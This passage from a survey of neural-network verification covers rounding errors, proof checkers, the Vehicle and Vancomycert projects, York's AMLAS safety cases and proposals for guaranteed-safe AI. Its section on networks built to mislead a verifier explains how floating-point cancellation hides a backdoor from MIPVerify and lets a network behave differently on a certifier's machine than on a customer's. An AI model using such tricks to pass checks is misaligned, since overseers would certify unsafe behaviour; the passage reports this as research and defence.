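York's proof compares the network with the old design. If the PID controller would let the Segway fall over on a steep ramp, a network that imitates it perfectly will do the same. But the conformance proof uses no equations for wheels or ramps, so it still holds when the ground changes. Oxford's proof is about the motion itself, which is what matters to the rider, but it does not cover the surrounding software. If a programming error delivers the controller's command a step late, the machine no longer follows the equations in the proof.

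The two kinds of result can support each other, because a certificate can show how small ε has to be. In the lane example, a robot that starts a step with |x| at most 1.5 ends it with |x| at most 1.35, which leaves a margin of 0.15. If an engineer replaces the controller with another network and proves that its output always stays within 0.1 of the old controller's, |x| is at most 1.45 after the step, and B(x) = |x| − 1.5 is still a valid certificate. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot could move from −1.5 to −1.55, and the step condition would fail. The limit of 0.15 comes from the plant's factor of 0.9 and the choice of barrier, not from the software.

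## When a proved network runs on a real computer

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

Double precision, a standard format, keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16 again. As a result,

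(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

On paper, the order of additions doesn't change a sum, but on a computer it can, because the computer rounds intermediate results. Most of a neural network's computation is adding up long sums, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and the software library. Many networks also use single precision, which keeps only about seven significant digits.

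Researchers outside York and Oxford did most of the work on this problem, but it affects how far the proofs from both universities can be trusted. York's fog proofs and its method for robot software rely on Marabou, and Oxford's verifiers use linear bounds and slope limits. All of these describe a network in real numbers.

### Counterexamples inside proved regions

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for pictures that a verifier had ruled out. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to resist slight changes, and did not tamper with them. Their verifier was MIPVerify, a complete tool that turns the question into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver, Gurobi. For each picture, they took three steps:

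1. They dimmed the picture until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust around it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the picture in that region where the correct label had the smallest lead.
3. They changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stayed inside the region. They hoped that rounding would push a wrong label ahead.

They repeated this for five ways of computing the same layers, all available in the PyTorch library. The table gives the number of successes out of 32 pictures.

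| How the computer ran the network | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, a second method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out. Of these, 32 came from the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more. In 18 cases the random changes weren't needed, because the running network already mislabelled the picture from step 2.

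A camera is very unlikely to record a picture dimmed to the exact edge of a proved region, but the networks were ordinary, so MIPVerify is not sound for networks as computers run them.

CROWN, which uses linear bounds, did better. It proved the network robust around 29 of the 32 original digits but around none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are somewhat loose. To produce a false proof with CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a network in which several layers of ReLUs are always on. CROWN merges such layers by multiplying their weights together in advance, whereas the running network computes one layer at a time and rounds differently. The correct label led by only 0.0000001, and the difference in rounding overturned that lead.

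Jia and Rinard argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Nobody has proved that the numerical error is smaller than this margin, and a dishonest designer can enlarge the error by scaling the network's scores.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered a supplier who wants an unsafe network certified. The network they built contains a unit that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2^53. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver may add the terms in another order and get 0, and the verifier then treats the unit as always off. The team tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify missed the counterexample every time.

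An inspector would notice a weight of 10^16, so the team also spread it over many layers. With 20 layers, weights averaging about 6.5 multiply to a large enough number. With a product of that size, the disguised network misled all three solvers in at least 92% of trials, and with larger products it misled them in every trial.

They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. Every test picture is within 0.05 of one that triggers the backdoor, so no picture is safe at a radius of 0.1. But MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

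Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion defends against the attack. This barely affects ordinary networks, but the two huge terms no longer cancel. About half the time, the change disables the backdoor permanently. In a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the pictures. The defence is specific to this attack, and the team expected that other attacks were possible.

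Floating-point arithmetic can make a network's behaviour depend on where it runs. A unit that adds 10^16, 1 and −10^16 from left to right outputs 0, but on a machine that adds the two large terms first it outputs 1. A designer could use that unit as a switch, so that the network behaves well on the certifier's computer and swaps its labels on the customer's. Testing on the certifier's computer would not reveal the switch. Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued model without being sound for the deployed network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes up this point.

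### How far the problem affects ordinary networks

The best evidence about networks that nobody has manipulated comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray tested a certifier that, like several of Oxford's tools, uses a slope limit to check whether the winning label can lose its lead. Other researchers had proved the certifier's code correct, and it computes with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network could make the certificates false.

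Murray found false certificates for all three networks he tried, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. The standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. At those radii, he searched around every certified test picture for an ordinary digital image with a different label and found none. The search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that rounding seldom matters for an honestly trained network with a reasonable margin.

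Murray then tampered with the networks. For the digit classifier, he added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding erases the small differences that separate the labels. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. For similar networks trained on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, he refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

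York's fog limits, such as a strength of 0.623, are much coarser than ordinary rounding errors. The lane-keeping certificate described earlier leaves a margin of 0.15 at each step, which is more than enough to cover the rounding errors in a controller with one ReLU. Failure rates measured by running the network already include the effects of rounding, as long as the tests use the same hardware and software as the vehicle. The risk from rounding is greatest when a property holds only narrowly or when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

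To correct for this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region and requires a correspondingly larger lead. His certifier rejected every certificate he had refuted, took milliseconds per picture, and lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard suggested instead restricting the network's weights and values to coarse fixed steps, which would let the computer eliminate rounding errors.

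Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the standard file formats for networks leave out details that affect rounding, so the few researchers who have done this write the network as C code and give it to a software verifier. The result applies only to that code, so switching to a faster library would require a new proof.

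### Small checkers for large verifiers

Ordinary software has the same weakness in principle. An engineer has to trust the verifier as well as the compiler and the hardware, which Hoare's proofs took for granted. Network verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature one correct as nearly infeasible.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but showing that no counterexample exists takes more evidence. The standard approach is to have the verifier write out its proof and let a much smaller program check it.

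The two-ReLU network from earlier shows what that evidence looks like. Its output y is the gap between two inputs that lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the property is that y never exceeds 0.3. In the branch where x1 ≥ x2, y equals x1 − x2. A counterexample would need y > 0.3, x1 ≤ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.4, but the last two conditions give x1 − x2 ≤ 0.2, which contradicts the first. The proof for this branch lists the inequalities to combine and the number to multiply each by, here 1. By Farkas's lemma, such a list exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The other branch has a similar list, and the checker confirms that the two branches cover every case.

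Marabou can produce proofs like this. Its original checker was part of Marabou. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it used floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect the check too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that avoids floating-point errors and has a formally verified core.

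Proofs can be very large, because every split adds to them. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write that verifiers also have to turn off some of their optimisations while writing proofs. They propose merging similar neurons to get a smaller network, and proving that the smaller network has the property and that its possible outputs include all those of the original. They had not yet evaluated the idea. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports an algorithm that makes Marabou's proofs about ten times smaller. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier on top of Marabou that writes its proofs in a standard format, so an independent program can check them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

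A proved checker can still mislead its users. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers that AI agents built for general-purpose logic solvers, with a proof that whatever the checker accepts is correct. In one test of an earlier design, a version deliberately broken to print "verified" every time it rejected a proof still passed verification.

An exact checker also protects against only one of the two sources of error. In Zombori's network, the solver's rounding hid a fault that exists in exact arithmetic, so the checker would reject the false proof. But it would accept the proof for Murray's altered networks, which is correct about real numbers even though the running network breaks the property.

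### One definition for running and proving

Besides rounding, conversion mistakes can make the running network differ from the proved one. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and verify a third version built from the file. George and colleagues list ordinary mistakes that can occur in these steps, such as treating the edges of a picture differently or swapping the order of the data. If the verified version differs from the one that runs, the proof is still valid but may not apply to the running network.

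TorchLean defines the network once in the proof assistant Lean. The same definition can use exact real numbers for a proof, rounded 32-bit numbers for running the network, or ranges for calculating bounds. TorchLean can also take bounds from an outside verifier such as CROWN and check them against that definition. But running a large network quickly requires code for graphics cards, and nobody has proved that code correct. TorchLean explicitly marks that code as outside the proof, so users can see what they still have to trust.

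### From the network to the program around it

A correct proof about a network covers only the numbers going in and coming out. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a language for connecting such a proof to one about the surrounding system. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network takes the current sensor reading r and the previous reading q, and outputs u, a change in sideways speed.

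If the car keeps drifting at the same rate, its next reading will be about 2r − q. The network has to obey one rule: whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

−1.25 < u + 2r − q < 1.25.

Sensor errors can change 2r − q by at most 0.75, and the wind can add at most 1. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. Its next reading is below 3.25, so the rule applies again at the next step, and the same reasoning holds at every later step.

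Daggitt and colleagues prove in the proof assistant Agda that any controller obeying the rule keeps the car on the road. Marabou proves that their network obeys it. The two tools use different units. The network's inputs run from 0 to 1 instead of from −4 to 4 metres, so a reading of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375, and Marabou checks half of the rule by searching for inputs with 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. Someone who wrote both versions by hand could easily make a mistake that neither tool would catch. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the rule once, in metres, and the program translates it for both tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a language that translates into the input of nine verifiers.

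Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file with Marabou's verdict, and Agda rejects the overall proof if the file has changed. This protects against a developer who retrains the network and forgets to verify it again. However, Agda does not check Marabou's proof, and the fingerprint doesn't protect against a bug in Marabou or Vehicle. Vehicle also still treats the network's numbers as real numbers.

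### A network that doses a drug

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle for a medical controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours, a network chooses a dose based on the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property to prove is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

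In their model of the body, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If K is the peak from one unit of the drug and c is the current concentration, the network has to satisfy

c + K × dose ≤ limit.

For example, if the limit is 40, the patient is at 30 and each gram adds at most 20, the dose can be at most half a gram. K is fixed for a given patient, so the condition is linear and Marabou can check it. The team then proved in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit indefinitely. As long as doses are far enough apart, every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one arrives. The total then never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak, and the condition keeps that sum within the limit.

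Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the proof. The training data came from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed simple rules, and the team did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety property. Their model treats the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models exist. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

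Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so the team had to require a dose greater than zero where they wanted to allow zero. But a patient exactly at the limit can't safely receive any dose. The team therefore requires the dose to be tiny when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and counts any dose that small as zero, as a real pump would also have to do.

The theorem also has a gap that Sirman and colleagues do not discuss. Its total concentration includes only the doses the controller gives, not any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. A patient who arrives with a concentration of 30 could therefore exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem. The gap looks simple to fix, since the same argument works if the total includes the earlier drug and that drug's concentration is already falling.

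## York's AMLAS: a safety argument in place of a proof

The vancomycin theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for any drug already in the patient's blood. Before relying on such a proof, a hospital needs reasons to believe that the proof covers the right things, and other evidence for whatever it leaves out. Engineers in safety-critical industries present these reasons and evidence in a safety case.

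Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Paterson and colleagues, who updated AMLAS in a 2025 journal paper, write that standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. Engineers also turned to safety cases when software first spread quickly into safety-related systems. The York team thinks machine learning is now at a similar point and has no established safety practice of its own.

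### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Engineers usually draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context, assumptions and the strategy for dividing a claim. Another symbol marks claims that still need support. In outline, part of York's argument for a road-sign detector in a self-driving car looks like this:

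```
Claim: the detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment
  Context: descriptions of the car, the roads and the detector
  Assumption: the car's safety analysis found the right requirements
  Strategy: argue separately about development and deployment
    Claim: the trained network meets the requirements
      Evidence: test results, formal proofs
    Claim: the detector still meets them once installed in the car
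      Evidence: tests on the car's own hardware
```

Unlike Hoare's proofs, which guarantee the conclusion if the premises are true, a safety case can have a false top claim even when all its evidence is genuine, because a detector that passes every test may fail on the next road. At each step, someone has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and a later discovery can overturn that judgement. However, a safety case lets engineers combine proofs with test results, inspections and expert opinion, and draw a conclusion about a car rather than a formula.

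### Six stages for a stop sign

In the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Hawkins explained that the team wrote AMLAS because they had found no clear and detailed process that fitted machine-learning development and produced the evidence a safety case needs. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers often have to return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

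Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a detector of stop signs in camera images. The example is illustrative, so its numbers are not measurements of a real detector.

In the *scoping* stage, engineers decide what the detector must do for the car to be safe. They might begin with the number of stop signs that a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs on those roads, they work out the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also need to know how many frames require a detection, and how far away the car must be to stop comfortably. The example has three requirements:

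- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames where there is one within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The right numbers depend on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate means a false stop sign about every ten seconds, so the car must not brake on the basis of a single frame. The 95% requirement is also ambiguous. If it is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while never detecting one sign in twenty.

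In the *requirements* stage, engineers translate these demands into terms that suit a network. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes match the true ones. They require the score to stay at or above 0.90 as rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of it vary over stated ranges. Each of these conditions has three or four levels, which gives up to 1,728 combinations.

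The engineers then have to show that the translated requirements are strong enough. In this example, 0.90 is too low, because a detector that found 90% of the signs, with perfect boxes and no false detections, would score 0.90 but fail the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues ask for such a check, through expert review or simulation, and warn that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety.

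The *learning* stage produces the network and a log of the developers' decisions. In the example, they choose YOLO because others have used it for driving, and start from the weights of a network trained for an autonomous truck. They train many candidates and choose one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. The log records the reasons for these choices, but it can't include a reason why a particular weight is 0.33.

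For *deployment*, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library. This library stores the weights with less precision, so the engineers repeat the verification on that computer.

Engineers also have to monitor the system after deployment. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark for the detector. Some problems show up only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

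### Data as part of the specification

Nobody can write a formula for what a stop sign looks like, so Paterson and colleagues treat the data, in this case labelled pictures, as an encoding of the specification. Engineers write requirements for the data and check that the data meets them, using four properties from the survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson.

| Property | Requirement in the example | How the engineers meet it |
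|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show signs used on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so they remove signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | They train the people who draw the boxes and check a random sample |
| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of examples | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out surplus speed limits |
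| Completeness | The images cover every feasible combination of conditions | They add artificial images of heavy rain |

Some of this changes what the system does, even though it looks like tidying up. Once the wildlife warnings are a single class, the network cannot tell a warning about deer from one about toads. That may be harmless, but it is a decision about the specification, and engineers can use AMLAS to record and defend it.

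Labelled data is only a partial specification. Hoare's postcondition covers every possible input, whereas a label gives the right answer for a single picture. A verifier can check that the network agrees with the labels, but the labels do not define what the network should do with any other image. Mistakes in the labels also become part of the specification. If people draw the boxes too small in every data set, a network that copies the mistake will do well in the tests.

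AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train the network on the first and compare candidate versions on the second. They never see the third, the verification data, so they can't tune the network to pass the final tests. The people who collect the verification data look for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

The 95% requirement, however, came from an acceptable number of misses per 1,000 miles, so checking it needs a separate random sample of ordinary driving.

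### What a formal proof needs before it counts

In the *verification* stage, engineers must show that the network meets each requirement on inputs it did not see during development. They can use tests, a formal proof or both. The part of the pattern for a formal proof is, in outline:

```
Claim: formal verification shows that the network has the formal property
  Justification: the property represents the intent of the safety requirement
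  Claim: the verifier's results prove the property
  Claim: the formal model represents the network and its environment well enough
```

A verifier such as Marabou provides evidence only that the property holds in the model. Engineers have to defend the property and the model separately.

Engineers need to justify the property they prove. For example, a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy the property for the vancomycin controller. Hawkins and colleagues consider a proof of local robustness meaningful only if engineers can translate the size of the pixel change into something that matters in use, such as a steering angle.

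The claim about the model can fail even if the property is right, as the experiments on rounding showed. Engineers can calculate a limit on rounding errors, but they can only learn from observation whether a formula for fog matches the fog on a road. Hawkins and colleagues include the claim in their pattern but give no guidance on how to support it.

For tests, engineers must also argue that the data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement and that the test platform is similar enough to the one in the car.

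Paterson and colleagues address fog with DeepCert, York's method for finding how much artificial fog a network can tolerate. Their graph shows the detector's score dropping below 0.90 once the fog strength ε exceeds 0.5. They write that engineers may argue that the detector meets the requirement if normal driving never involves fog that thick. They label the graph illustrative, so 0.5 is not a measured limit for any detector.

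With a real graph, the engineers would still have to relate DeepCert's simple fog formula to visibility on real roads. The graph also plots an average score, so individual signs could become undetectable in much thinner fog. It would be a proof only if a verifier covered every fog strength between the plotted points, and DeepCert's published proofs cover labels but not boxes. For the boxes, Paterson and colleagues would use another verification method that covers small changes to the image. They acknowledge that formal verification cannot yet handle many of the networks that industry uses.

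### SMIRK: a complete safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) believe their paper *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is the first full account of AMLAS being applied by people who did not invent it. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules.

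The team wanted to prevent two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if SMIRK brakes hard for a traffic cone, the driver cannot prevent it. The anomaly detector is meant to reduce such false alarms.

Borg and colleagues kept the task simple. The car drives on rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS called for 34 items, including requirements, data sets, logs and arguments.

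The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team added five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, as objects the network should ignore. They used three of the figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification, which used 208,884 images. The team verified the network only by testing, because they considered testing much more mature than formal verification for such networks.

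| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

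(The percentages in the top row are lower than the true detection rates, because the team divided by all images, including some with no pedestrian. They took the 93% limit from an example in York's guidance and then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK.)

The network alone produced too many false detections. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK rejected every plain shape, and the remaining false detections were inaccurate boxes around real people. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK then met all its requirements.

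The last row contradicts that conclusion. The original requirement is that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, SMIRK misses no pedestrian in more than one image, so at most 1% of runs may contain two or more misses. The team instead compared 2.3% with a limit of 3%. Neither version of SMIRK meets every requirement as originally worded, because the version with the anomaly detector fails this one and the version without it fails the one on false detections.

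The team's tables also show that the anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of these were of the construction worker. Within that distance, the full system missed the worker about ten times as often as the child. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, but most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply.

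A likely reason is that nobody in the training data wore work clothes. Keeping the figures separate made the verification more independent but the development data less complete. SMIRK also rejects an object permanently once it has classed it as an anomaly, so a single bad frame could stop the car from braking for that worker.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the network worked correctly, but the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at 58 km/h, almost its initial speed. In another 13 scenarios, SMIRK never braked for a plain shape. The team reports that all 38 scenarios also passed with their numbers randomly changed by up to 10%.

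These results come from a simulator that contains only what someone puts in it, so SMIRK never had to ignore a deer or a parked bicycle. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Use in industry and standards

AMLAS has its clearest official support in health care. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists health care considerations for developers to review alongside AMLAS. A project led by NHS Digital had found that AMLAS aligned closely with clinical practice, according to the University of York's *Seeking safety in autonomous systems*. Researchers have also applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define which treatments would be unsafe.

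Paterson and colleagues say that, in defence, AMLAS supported *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introduction published by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The two groups are linked through Rob Ashmore of Dstl, who co-wrote the survey that AMLAS grew out of.

Paterson and colleagues make the same claim of influence about ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers AI in safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. ISO's summary describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to an object detector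 and develops an assurance argument for the detector. The specification therefore calls for the same kind of reasoning as AMLAS. That similarity fits the claim of influence but does not prove it, and a manufacturer can follow the specification without using York's patterns.

In aerospace, the evidence is an application rather than official guidance. Hawkins and other researchers wrote a full safety case for a satellite system that detects wildfires, covering both missed fires and false alarms. The web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, quotes Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect. He describes the wildfire mission as simulated and says the company is now using AMLAS in work on other space technologies. The centre also says that new standards refer to AMLAS but does not name them.

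York has since made AMLAS part of the BIG Argument, a framework for whole systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes the framework in *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may overlook evidence against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to be involved only occasionally and towards the end. To counter this bias, the paper proposes that engineers search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument, and record how they dealt with each one. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias itself as a possible defeater.

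SMIRK shows why these precautions matter. The team formally inspected its requirements and used independent testers, but the limit on repeated misses rose from 1% to 3% between the requirement and the results. A proof checker would reject a proof of a 3% limit if the theorem specified 1%. In a safety case, a person has to notice the difference, and anyone writing a countercase would have good reason to compare the numbers. To its credit, the team published the whole case, so readers can find the discrepancy.

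Concerns about liability can also make a safety case less transparent. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what. They admit that this weakens the work.

Another objection is that engineers have no agreed way to measure how much confidence a safety case deserves. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls this an open research field and proposes a way to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. The result of such a calculation depends on how the doubts about the claims are related. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the same mistake would make all ten false, it is 95%. *Safety Case Templates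 for Autonomous Systems* therefore requires a further claim that the method of calculation is valid. AMLAS has engineers justify why their evidence is sufficient but does not turn that judgement into a number.

There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Their long use in the nuclear and rail industries shows that regulators and engineers find them useful, but those industries changed in many other ways too. For AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", and they expect their further case studies to provide qualitative insights. Borg and colleagues did not build a second version of SMIRK without AMLAS, so their study can't show whether the method improved the system.

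The best reply is that a safety case makes gaps easier to find. The threshold of 0.90, the changed limit and the construction worker are visible because someone had to write down the requirements and results. This is a good reason to write one, but finding a gap improves safety only if someone fixes it.

### What AMLAS covers

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so if the car's designers overlooked a hazard, the argument about the detector can be sound and the car still dangerous. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with guidance for whole systems, such as York's SACE or the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. They list three questions as still open:

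- how to define precise measures for safety requirements
- how to justify the four data properties in terms of safety
- how to check that the requirements and evidence remain valid throughout a system's life

The method is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples before putting it into use. The AI Clinician already went beyond this because it uses reinforcement learning, for which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents an extension called AMLAS-RL. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that existing work is much harder to apply to newer driving models that combine vision with instructions in words.

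Paterson and colleagues state that their paper is mainly about traditional networks, such as image classifiers, and not large language models. Developers can derive requirements for a stop-sign detector from its single task and known set of labels, but a general-purpose language model has no defined list of tasks to derive them from. Other researchers have proposed separate kinds of safety case for the most capable language models.

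## Proposals to extend proof to general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI system has no defined list of tasks, so a full specification for it looks infeasible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a verifier must approve everything such a system produces before it takes effect. The 17 authors include Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford, and Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier described how hard it is to model a car's surroundings. David Dalrymple was running a research programme on the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government funds.

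### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three components:

- *World model:* a set of equations or rules that predicts how each of the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- *Safety specification:* a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- *Verifier:* a program that produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

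Oxford's certificates for controllers already have all three, in the form of equations of motion, a region to avoid and an SMT solver. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI that may be more capable than people and act in settings that nobody can fully describe.

They argue that testing alone can't ensure that an AI system is safe. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A designer can even hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing what triggers it.

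The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Tests that try to switch particular internal parts of a system, as Oxford's coverage tools do, would be at level 5. A sound limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. The paper requires at least level 8 for strong guarantees.

### Balancing a power grid

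Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid operator asks a large language model to plan the next hour. The world model says that demand will lie between 900 and 1,100 megawatts and wind power between 100 and 300. A gas plant runs at a steady output, and a battery can supply or absorb up to 200 megawatts to make up any difference. Supply then matches demand as long as

−200 ≤ demand − wind − gas ≤ 200.

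The AI proposes running the gas plant at 800 megawatts. The middle expression is at most 1,100 − 100 − 800 = 200 and at least 900 − 300 − 800 = −200, so the plan passes for every combination of demand and wind in the model. If the AI had proposed 750, the verifier would have rejected the plan, because a demand of 1,100 with wind at 100 leaves a gap of 250.

None of the AI's weights appear in this proof. The two subtractions are the same even if the AI has hundreds of billions of weights and arrived at 800 by luck or for a bad reason. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore don't require anyone to understand the AI.

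The operator could instead ask for a controller that adjusts the gas plant every minute. If that controller is a small neural network, the proof involves its weights, but still not those of the large model that designed it.

The approved plan can still cause a blackout. Supplying 200 megawatts for an hour takes 200 megawatt-hours, and a battery that holds only 100 will be flat after half an hour. The world model limits the battery's power but leaves out its stored energy, so the verifier cannot detect the problem.

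### Can anyone model the world well enough?

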